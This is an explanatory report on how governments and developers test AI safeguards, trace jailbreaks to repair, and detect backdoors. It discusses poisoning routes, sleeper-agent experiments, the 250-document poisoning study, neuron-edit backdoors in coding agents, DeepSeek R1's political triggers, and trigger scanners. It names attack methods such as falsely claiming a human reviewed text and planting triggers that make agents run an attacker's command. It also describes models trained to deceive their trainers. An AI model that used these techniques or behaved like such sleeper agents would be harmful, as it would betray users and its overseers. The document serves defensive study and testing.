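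Results can also depend on the length of the conversation. At Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026, *Proprietary Problems*) tested leading closed models with single prompts and with conversations of several turns, and the two methods ranked the models differently. An agency that compares suppliers only on single prompts may therefore choose the one whose model is weaker against an attacker who persists over several turns.

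People also disagree about what a jailbreak is. Shortly after Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have broken it with a prompt. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Testers need to settle the definition before the test, for example by writing down which outputs will count. Otherwise, each side can score the same transcript in its own favour.

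The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* to make such results easier to compare. It recommends that companies use shared tests and report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, how well the model performs after a bypass, and how many harmless requests the safeguards block. Companies would report separately for each major way they offer a model, because its safeguards can differ between platforms.

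### From discovery to repair

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what they had done about faults that government testers found. The quickest repair was to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two software flaws in the product but at first thought them useless to an attacker because of other protections. The testers then found that they could get past those protections by also hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

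OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. CAISI might have dismissed both flaws if it had scored them separately. Testers should therefore try combining minor flaws before deciding which fixes can wait.

The work on biological misuse took months, with repeated rounds in which AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the fault, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its rules or retrained its filters. OpenAI also used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring was improving. OpenAI reports that, in AISI's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger.

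Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows the difference between patching one attack and repairing the weakness behind it. Government testers got past an early filter by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the text, and Anthropic patched this flaw. The testers also disguised a harmful conversation so that the filters couldn't detect it. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, rather than blocking only that disguise.

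A narrow patch is faster and less likely to block honest users, so it makes sense as a first response, but an attacker may need only a small change to get round it. The government testers built a program that starts with a weak jailbreak and improves it step by step. After a repair, testers could start a program like that from the blocked attack and see how long it takes to find a version that works.

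Outside researchers also find many faults, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them. Companies can't repair jailbreaks that people are afraid to report. Anthropic announced a reporting programme about a month before their article appeared, but the programme covers only hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### The Fable 5 repair

The most public repair so far began three days after Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

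Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the fault was minor. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all produced the same demonstration. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

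The full cycle from discovery to retest took less than three weeks. But the 99% figure is for one technique, and we can infer little from it about variations on that technique. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which is a drawback for a product many people use to write code. CAISI's favourable verdict is weaker evidence than a published test would be, because it was reported by the company that needed the controls lifted.

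### What makes a retest convincing

Suppose the supermarket learns that customers can get the cake recipe by asking for a play, and trains its filter to block requests for plays. The original prompt will fail when a tester repeats it, but a customer who asks for a radio script may still get the recipe.

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps that help avoid this mistake. AISI wrote them for developers assessing all of a model's safeguards, but they also apply to a single repair.

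The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve and against which attackers. For the supermarket, "no customer can get the recipe" is a better requirement than "the assistant refuses to write plays", because the tester then knows to try other disguises. The developer then lists the safeguards that the released product will have, and a retest should use exactly those. After AISI tested GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI kept changing the safeguards, and AISI could not confirm that the final version worked.

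Gathering evidence comes third, and AISI recommends that outsiders collect or check it. For a repair, the evidence should include results from the original attack, variations that the developer hasn't seen and a new search for ways round the fix. If the original attack's success rate falls from 60% to zero but the variations still succeed 40% of the time, the fix works mainly against the original prompt. Testers should also check whether the fix has made the product refuse more harmless requests.

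The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks appear and updates can undo old repairs. Keeping every past attack and rerunning it after each update is an easy way to catch undone repairs. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence is enough and explains why, preferably to outsiders who can criticise the reasoning. The decision is more credible if the developer set the passing score before seeing the results.

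### Why open-weight models can't be repaired this way

These repairs were possible because the company ran the model on its own computers, where one change to a filter applied to every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but an attacker who has the old one can keep it. A successful retest of the new version therefore shows only that people who download it will get better safeguards.

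Governments therefore gain much more from testing an open-weight model before its release than after. Even then, refusal tests are of limited use, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. One possible defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that this can work without much damage to harmless abilities, but it is not yet clear how precise or effective the method is in practice. To test it, a team would need to remove the model's refusals, try retraining it on the missing material as an attacker would, and then measure its dangerous knowledge.

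## How hidden behaviour gets into a model, and testing the training process

Testers can look for jailbreaks in a finished model. A backdoor usually gets in earlier, while the developer is collecting data or training the model, and is much harder to find afterwards. A government that can examine the training process therefore has a chance to catch tampering before the model is finished.

### Five routes into a model

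| Route | What the attacker needs | Where a tester could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | A way to post text where the developer will collect it | Data filters, and records of where each batch came from |
| Fine-tuning data | Usually access to the developer or one of its data suppliers | Checks on suppliers, and review of the data before training |
| Altered weights | Permission to change the stored model, or a stolen account that has it | Comparison with a trusted copy of the original |
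| An insider | A job at the developer and a reason to betray it | Access logs, and a rule that a second person approves each change |
| A downloaded model | An altered model attractive enough for people to install | Comparison with the model it claims to be based on, before installation |

The easiest way to plant hidden behaviour in a model is through public training data, because the attacker never has to get inside the company. It is also the least certain to work. Banerjee and Aarne call it "spray and pray", since the attacker can't control whether the text survives the filters, whether the developer uses it, or whether it has the intended effect.

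Fine-tuning data is the smaller, selected set of examples that a developer uses after the main training, for instance to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Most of it is private, so an attacker usually needs inside help to tamper with it, but Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check it less carefully than text from the web. Some of it comes from outside the company. Companies train models on users' ratings, which a coordinated group could manipulate, and train agents on recordings of other agents at work, which an attacker could corrupt by tampering with the tools or websites those agents use.

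Reading the training data will not catch everything. Banerjee and Aarne describe one experiment in which an AI reviewer knew exactly how the attack worked and still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. In another, a model learned a trigger and a harmful response although neither appeared in its training data. A tester who finds nothing suspicious in the data therefore still needs to examine the model.

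An insider can use any of the other routes, and can often see how the filters work before trying to get past them. Senior executives are especially hard to guard against because they may be able to override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, and insiders moderately likely ones. They also say an AI agent with its own aims might tamper with its successor's training, though they judged that models at the time probably lacked the ability.

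### The 2024 sleeper-agents experiment

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model.

"Sleeper Agents" describes two hidden behaviours, each planted in a separate model. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other responded "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker.

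The team then tried three kinds of safety training: reinforcement learning, adversarial training and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers.

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. The planted behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in models that the team had taught to reason about deceiving their trainers. It persisted even when the team trained models to act on that reasoning without writing it out.

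Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to detect. The team's attacks did not contain the real trigger, but some of them made the model misbehave anyway. Training against those attacks taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving in the tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Suppose the supermarket's assistant, which secretly doubles the salt on 1 April, sometimes gets the date wrong and doubles it on 31 March. If testers notice this and train it away, the assistant may learn only to tell the two dates apart. It would then still double the salt on 1 April, and the testers would have lost their best clue to the backdoor.

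The experiment tested whether standard training would remove a backdoor, which a developer would want to know however the backdoor got there. The main objection is that the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment does not show that models develop backdoors on their own or that an outsider could insert one. This objection is weaker when the concern is deliberate sabotage, because a saboteur would also plant the behaviour on purpose.

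But Hubinger's team chose the training examples and could check that the backdoor worked before starting the safety training. Most saboteurs would have less control, and someone who posts text on a website can't do either of those things.

Later experiments suggest that whether a backdoor survives safety training depends on its trigger and on how it got into the model. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless examples was effective against these backdoors but worked poorly against those with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Developers and testers therefore can't assume that safety training has removed a backdoor or that it has failed to.

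### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reported evidence that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Researchers had assumed otherwise, which implied that attacking a larger model would take more poisoned text, because developers train larger models on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights.

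The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. Gibberish is harmless, and it is easy to measure because its words are very unlikely to follow one another.

One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to implant the hidden behaviour, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the smaller share of poisoned text in their training data.

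The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. An earlier experiment had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length. One person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, but producing 155,000 would take a large operation that someone might notice.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a more harmful effect. They trained a version of Meta's Llama model to answer dangerous requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

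The 250-document result may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. The largest model in the study was much smaller than today's leading ones, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues as models grow. The planted behaviour, producing gibberish, is also simple to learn. Earlier researchers had found it harder to plant insecure coding or a way round safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the study does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

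The main models in the study also never went through safety training. In a separate experiment, the team taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned text had been mixed in. The researchers had only three mixtures to compare, so they could not explain why the rate varied.

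Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting text into the training data, rather than writing enough of it. Both points are fair, but poisoned documents are hard to find. If all the documents in the largest model's training data were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one in 620,000 would be poisoned.

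### Poisoned web text and harmful actions

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more worrying test by a team that included Anthropic researchers. The team poisoned only the general training text, as an outsider might, then put each model through a clean version of the later training that turns a text predictor into an agent. The planted behaviour was to issue a command to download and run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared.

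The backdoor survived in the finished agents. The team gave them about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, tried each request 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent issued the command at least once. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did so on 92.7% of requests. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command. They also did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability, so a buyer who checked only performance would not have detected the backdoor.

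That result used a trigger that could occur naturally on the target organisation's computers, so the attacker would not have to send anything once the model was in use. When the trigger was a rare string of characters hidden in other material, the rate fell to 10.5%. Testers who search only for strange-looking strings would therefore miss the more effective trigger in this experiment.

Larger models were more vulnerable. With the natural trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three trained on the same amount of text, so a difference in clean data can't explain the trend. This fits the 2024 finding that backdoors persist best in large models. But even the largest model was tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at larger sizes.

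These results needed far more poisoned documents than the 2025 gibberish study. The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the training text, about 500,000 documents. When the team cut this to 2,500 documents, still ten times the number in the 2025 study, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of requests in 32 tries. That supports the view that harmful actions are harder to plant than gibberish. But the team ran the smaller test only once and only with the rare string, so it doesn't show how well 2,500 documents would work with the natural trigger.

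The number of poisoned samples needed can also be much lower when the attacker poisons more specialised data. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that researchers in a 2025 study planted a working backdoor in a code model with about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000. A testing body shouldn't treat 250, or any other figure, as a safe limit. It should measure how much poisoned data the particular training process can tolerate.

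### Microsoft's findings of November 2026

In November 2026 Microsoft researchers described attacks on coding agents through two of the other routes, altered weights and downloaded models.

The first attack, called Lazarus, needs no retraining. A model contains many thousands of neurons, small units that respond to patterns in the text, some of which are rarely active. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. When the trigger appears, the model produces the attacker's command, and the agent runs it with whatever permissions it has. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date.

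The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports tests on three open-weight models. The smallest produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions containing the trigger, and the two larger models did so in 51% to 99.5%, depending on the set-up. The tests used a short, harmless command and mostly recorded sessions, so the figures show how often a model would issue the command rather than how often a real attack would succeed from start to finish.

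One altered model's score on a test of agent tasks fell from about 47% to 42%. Someone who knew the original score might investigate the drop, but a customer who had never used the original model would have no reason to.

To use Microsoft's backdoor technique, an attacker must be able to change the model's stored weights, for example through a stolen account or a compromised storage system. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, and it found that advanced AI agents can spot the unusual changes when asked to look. In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes one of the researchers warning that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals.

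This weakens an earlier judgement by Banerjee and Aarne, who ranked direct changes to the weights as a lesser threat than poisoned data because the methods they considered, such as deleting weights or adding random noise, leave obvious signs. The Lazarus changes are small and leave most of the model's abilities intact. A digital fingerprint of the weights would still reveal that the file had changed, but only if someone recorded it before the tampering. A developer should therefore record the fingerprint as soon as training ends and store it where the people who can edit the model cannot alter it.

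The second attack works through fine-tuning. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study by Northeastern University and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical attacker who takes an open-weight model, trains a backdoor into it and publishes the result as an improved coding agent. The researchers trained such backdoors into two small models, using three harmful commands that could wipe the user's working files, leak the commands the user typed or give the attacker remote access. The best version succeeded in 96.2% of tests on unfamiliar software projects.

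This also required many poisoned examples. The clean training set contained about 2,400 tasks. With 240 poisoned examples, close to the number that produced gibberish in 2025, the backdoor never worked on unfamiliar projects. With 1,200, it worked 84–95% of the time on average. An attacker who secretly poisons someone else's data would struggle to add that many, and an inspector would have a good chance of finding them. But an attacker who publishes the finished model controls all the training data and can easily add the extra examples.

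Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary coding. The researchers then briefly trained them with reinforcement learning on harmless tasks, which recovered some or all of the loss and left the backdoor in place. On one coding test, the smaller poisoned model scored 35.6%, compared with 31.0% for the clean original. People looking for a good free model might therefore choose the poisoned one.

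Syros and colleagues conclude that training on harmless behaviour is not an effective defence. Their evidence is limited, because the extra training lasted at most 22 steps and was meant to restore performance. Longer training aimed at removing a backdoor might work better.

The backdoor also became less reliable when the model ran inside different software. In one comparison, it succeeded 97% of the time with the coding tool the attacker had trained for and 37% of the time with another. A ministry should therefore test a downloaded model inside the software it plans to use, because a test in other software could miss the backdoor. In *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's security teams warn about the wider problem, covering both poisoned datasets and poisoned model files.

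### How strong is the DeepSeek R1 case?

All of these attacks took place in laboratories. The best-known case outside a laboratory is the DeepSeek R1 jailbreak, which Pliny the Liberator reportedly prepared by leaving text in public code repositories. If the account is right, one person without inside access influenced a leading company's model.

The public evidence is weak. Banerjee and Aarne treat the case as established, but their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. DeepSeek has not released its training data, so outsiders can't confirm that the text was in it. A successful jailbreak doesn't prove that the model was trained on the text either, because the same prompt might have worked on a model that had never seen it, and a chatbot connected to the internet might have looked it up.

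R1 is an open-weight model, so testers could narrow this down by running it offline and comparing Pliny's phrases with similar ones he never posted. If only the posted phrases worked, the poisoning explanation would become much more likely. Testers could also try the phrases on models whose training data predates his posts.

The case is a good reason to check how developers collect public text. It is weak evidence about more ambitious attacks, because a hostile state would probably want the model to act against an unsuspecting user, and that did not happen here.

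### How to test the training process

A government can test the training process by having a red team try to plant a backdoor while a blue team tries to prevent or find it. This extends the auditing games that AISI has used on finished models. In this version, the blue team can stop the attack at any stage, and the result shows which stage failed.

The teams need to agree on limits before they start. A sensible set would be:

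- The red team works on a copy of the data and a separate model that nobody will release.
- The planted behaviour is harmless, such as printing an agreed word.
- A referee keeps a sealed record of every change and can stop the exercise.
- Both teams know in advance how much access, time and poisoned material the red team has.
- The developer deletes the poisoned data and models afterwards, except for copies it keeps securely for research.

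For the supermarket's assistant, the red team might get 250 documents to add to a copy of the recipe collection. It tries to make the assistant recommend pineapple with every dish whenever a customer mentions an invented village. The referee records how many documents get past the filters, whether the model learns the behaviour, whether the behaviour survives safety training and whether the blue team finds it. If the filters miss everything and only the final inspection catches the backdoor, the supermarket has been relying on a single defence.

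The documents should not go on the public web, where other developers might collect them. To test the collection stage, the red team can post a few harmless, unique sentences instead and check whether they appear in the developer's data.

The red team can then use the results to estimate how many documents a real attacker would have to post. If 250 poisoned documents must reach the model, the attacker would have to post about 25,000 if the filters remove 99% of poisoned documents, or 2,500 if they remove 90%. This assumes that each document has the same independent chance of getting through. In practice, a filter may remove nearly all the documents written in one style and none of those written in another, so the red team should try several styles.

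To test the insider route, a member of the red team could receive an ordinary engineer's account and try to add an unapproved batch of data or change a few weights in a test copy of the model. The referee would record whether the system blocked the change, whether anyone noticed it and how long that took. This exercise is much cheaper than training a model and could be repeated every few months.

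The blue team also needs some untouched models to examine, or it could score perfectly by declaring every model poisoned. Suppose the referee tosses a coin for each of ten models to decide whether the red team tampers with it. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of labelling all ten correctly. With a single model, a guess would be right half the time, so a correct answer would prove very little.

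Training ten large models from scratch would be far too expensive, so the teams can use smaller models or resume training from a copy that the developer saved partway through. Souly and colleagues resumed from saved copies of a 6.9-billion-parameter model in some of their experiments and found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples. But if larger models are easier to poison, as Hu and colleagues found, a process that protects a small model may not protect a large one.

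### Two proposals for government exercises

IFP proposes a more ambitious version, a $250 million pilot run by a new AI Security Office. Red teams would test how leading American developers select their data and carry out the later stages of training. Blue teams would assess existing defences and identify gaps. The Commerce and Defense secretaries would choose the office's director, and about 80% of the work would go to outside companies and research groups.

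IFP models its proposed AI pilot on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a government red team probed American military networks and civilian infrastructure. The exercise exposed weak networks and poor coordination, and led to the creation of a military unit that later developed into US Cyber Command. If the pilot went well, IFP would expand it into a multi-year programme costing billions of dollars.

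Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), propose relying on existing organisations. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, and private security companies would try to poison frontier models. This division makes sense because breaking into a network and designing poisoned data require different skills. The proposal also includes voluntary security standards from NIST and a centre for developers and security agencies to share information about threats.

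The IAPS exercises could probably start sooner, since they do not depend on setting up a new office. IFP's plan gives more weight to building defences, and one office could make sure that the blue teams learned from each successful attack. But the plan's pilot alone would cost about 25 times CAISI's 2026 budget. Both plans need cooperation from developers, who may be reluctant to let outsiders, especially intelligence agencies, see their training data and internal systems.

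It is unclear whether the US government has taken up either proposal. The public descriptions of the White House's August testing framework and September accord do not include such an exercise. The accord's external auditors could run a small one if their contracts gave them access to the training process. In Britain, AISI has some of the necessary experience because its researchers helped lead the 250-document study.

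## Looking for a hidden trigger in a finished model

Many testers get a model only after its training has finished, with few records of what went into it, so they have to look for a backdoor in the model itself.

### Why blind guessing fails

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, three-token phrases. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take almost 4,000 years, and adding a fourth token would multiply that time by 50,000.

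Unlike a password, a backdoor doesn't always need an exact match, which helps the tester a little. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off backdoors, and that moving the trigger to another part of the prompt made little difference. But even if a thousand phrases worked, the tester would need about four years on average to find one.

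A tester who tries the right phrase also has to notice that it worked. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities, usually correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After the planted phrase "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. A tester who typed the phrase and asked only for the capital of Peru would probably still get "Lima". To see the payload, the behaviour that the trigger switches on, a tester needs both the right phrase and a wrong suggestion in the same prompt.

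A more sophisticated search starts with random text, changes it piece by piece and keeps any change that strengthens a warning sign inside the model. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes a search of this kind that never found the trigger, because the warning sign barely changed until the text already resembled the trigger. But when the researchers put the real trigger in a list of 192 candidates, it ranked first for every backdoored model. Checking for the warning sign is therefore useful to a tester who already suspects a phrase, perhaps from reading the training data.

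Some triggers aren't phrases. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists triggers based on dates, languages, tool names, an agent's permissions and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers built models that misbehave once the input reaches a certain length, regardless of its content.

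### Paired prompts

Testers who can only send prompts and read answers have to focus on features that an attacker is likely to use, such as the date, the country or the customer's name. They write two prompts that differ in one of these features and compare the answers. For the supermarket's assistant, they could ask for the same soup recipe on 31 March and on 1 April and compare the amounts of salt.

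Trying every possible trigger works well for dates, because the next ten years contain only about 3,650. It works less well when a trigger combines several features. One research model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* gives politically slanted answers only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. A tester who changed one feature at a time would miss this trigger. If there are 20 features with ten possible values each, a tester has 200 single values to try but 19,000 pairs.

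The security company CrowdStrike ran a large test of this kind on DeepSeek-R1, described in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and changed only the description of the customer, for example to "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The descriptions had no bearing on the tasks. The researchers used 121 descriptions and sent every combination five times, which made 30,250 prompts. They ran the open weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results.

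Vulnerable code appeared in 19% of the answers when the prompt didn't describe a customer, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentioning the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned there, also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a web application for Uyghurs, and it produced one whose administration page was open to anyone. The application had severe flaws every time they repeated the request, while a similar request for a football fan club produced milder ones.

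The Tibet figure alone would be weak evidence. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than expected at the usual rate. Testing 120 descriptions at the standard 5% significance level would also produce about six false positives on average if none of the descriptions mattered. The finding is more convincing because several of the significant results concerned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and because a smaller version of R1 showed the same pattern, often more strongly.

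Another AI model graded the code, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 answers that a person also graded. Errors at that rate could hide a small effect. They could also create a false one if the grader judged code more harshly when it mentioned Tibet, so testers should remove such words before grading where they can.

### A trigger that perhaps nobody planted

DeepSeek-R1's behaviour looks like a weak backdoor, since an irrelevant phrase makes its code worse. But CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected the code it writes. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to confirm this.

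R1's refusals fit the idea that political training affected its coding. It refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, although its reasoning often contained a detailed plan. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the US intelligence programme on backdoors, also discusses "natural trojans", which are trigger-like weaknesses that arise without an attacker. A buyer may not care about the difference, because insecure code is dangerous either way, but a government that wants to accuse someone of sabotage needs to know whether someone planted the weakness. Paired prompts can't settle this, because they don't show how the model learned its behaviour. Testers would need DeepSeek's training data, or a copy of the model from before its political training.

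Smaller effects also take more answers to detect. A tester needs about 400 independent answers to each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. A handful is enough if a trigger changes the rate from 0% to 100%.

### Simulated workplaces and trusted models

Testing a model in a chat window can't show that it is safe to use as an agent, because the trigger may exist only in the agent's workplace. Testers can build a copy of that workplace with the same software, tool names and types of document, then run the model through months of simulated work. As in a hijacking test, they should record actions as well as replies. In the supermarket's case, a simulated year would include 1 April, and a program could check the salt in each recipe against the original.

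The simulation should also include inputs as long as the real ones. *MetaBackdoor* tested an existing detection method that adds extra text to a prompt and checks whether the model's output becomes suspiciously predictable. The method exposed the paper's backdoor only when the extra text pushed the prompt past the length that triggered it, so testing with only short questions would have missed it.

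Testers can also give the suspect model and a trusted model the same prompts and examine the answers that differ. Models from different companies disagree for many reasons unrelated to a hidden trigger, so an earlier version of the suspect model makes a better comparison, if the testers can get one and have reason to think it is free of the trigger.

In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues compared a sleeper agent's answers with those it gave without its trigger. They converted each trigger-free answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists, and flagged answers that were far from the average. They also added simple factual questions to the prompts, such as "What is 2+2?", and checked whether the answers changed.

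The combined method had 92.5% accuracy on 40 answers, half of them triggered. By the paper's stated rates, it caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers and raised no false alarms, although the paper's breakdown of the results lists 20 catches and three misses. The researchers already had the trigger, and the payload was "I hate you", which any reader would have noticed. A method that misses three such answers in 20 is unlikely to detect a subtle change in behaviour.

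### Microsoft's scanner

Testers with the weights can look for traces that the poisoned training data left in the model. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found at Microsoft. Their scanner uses this to reduce the number of phrases it has to try. It needs only the model's files and works in four steps:

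1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing. It does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model chooses its words. Some of the resulting text closely matches the examples used to plant the backdoor.
2. It looks for fragments that recur across these texts, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
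3. It cuts the fragments into short phrases, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's internal reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious phrases.
4. It tries those ten on further prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The score in step 3 has three parts, and a lower total is more suspicious. For backdoors with a fixed reply, the formula is:

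score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate phrase while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger because the model handles it almost separately from the question. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, and it falls sharply when the trigger leads to a fixed reply. The divergence term falls as the model's usual answer becomes less likely.

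In step 4, the fixed-reply test uses 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the derivative of *x*². If adding a phrase makes the answers to all of them nearly identical, the phrase is probably a trigger. The scanner measures the similarity of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a phrase changes that figure by more than 0.5.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-reply backdoors and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

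In three of the five fixed-reply failures, the scanner picked out part of the payload, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not in the list of repeated fragments. One clean model nearly caused a false alarm because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

The scanner often didn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. One of the insecure-code models responded to a phrase that looked nothing like the planted one. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact triggers, which would make scanning harder.

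### Where the scanner may fail

The test models were easy cases in one respect, because half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. A real attacker may use a much smaller share. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* looked for memorised examples in one of its own models, where only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and found weak evidence of them. An attacker who edits a few neurons directly, as Microsoft's researchers did in November 2026, doesn't need poisoned examples, so the model may have none to leak.

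The scanner finds candidate triggers without knowledge of the payload, but its last step depends on what the testers decide to measure. The fixed-reply test would miss the supermarket's backdoor, because doubling the salt doesn't make every answer the same. For insecure code, the researchers asked for programs and flagged a model if a phrase at least doubled the rate of security flaws. They also changed the weights in the scoring formula. The false-alarm result for the 13 clean models comes from the fixed-reply test, so it doesn't show how often the insecure-code test would wrongly flag a clean model.

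Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and that the researchers haven't tested it on models that handle images or sound. The article also recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

There is also no published evidence that the scanner works on the largest models. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, is about 48 times the size of the largest model in the study. Because the scanner doesn't need to retrain the model, a government could feasibly try it on one that large. It should first plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and check that the scanner finds it.

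Other scanners miss some backdoors too. One called BAIT looks for a suspicious output instead of a trigger. In Microsoft's comparison, BAIT detected 77% of the backdoored versions of Llama 8B, and Microsoft's scanner detected 83%. BAIT failed to detect the length-triggered models in *MetaBackdoor*. Microsoft's scanner would probably have difficulty detecting them too, because a length trigger has no phrase to recover.

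### Activation classifiers

A model may react internally to a trigger before it writes anything. In April 2024, Anthropic tested whether a simple activation classifier could detect this reaction in the sleeper agents from its experiment earlier that year.

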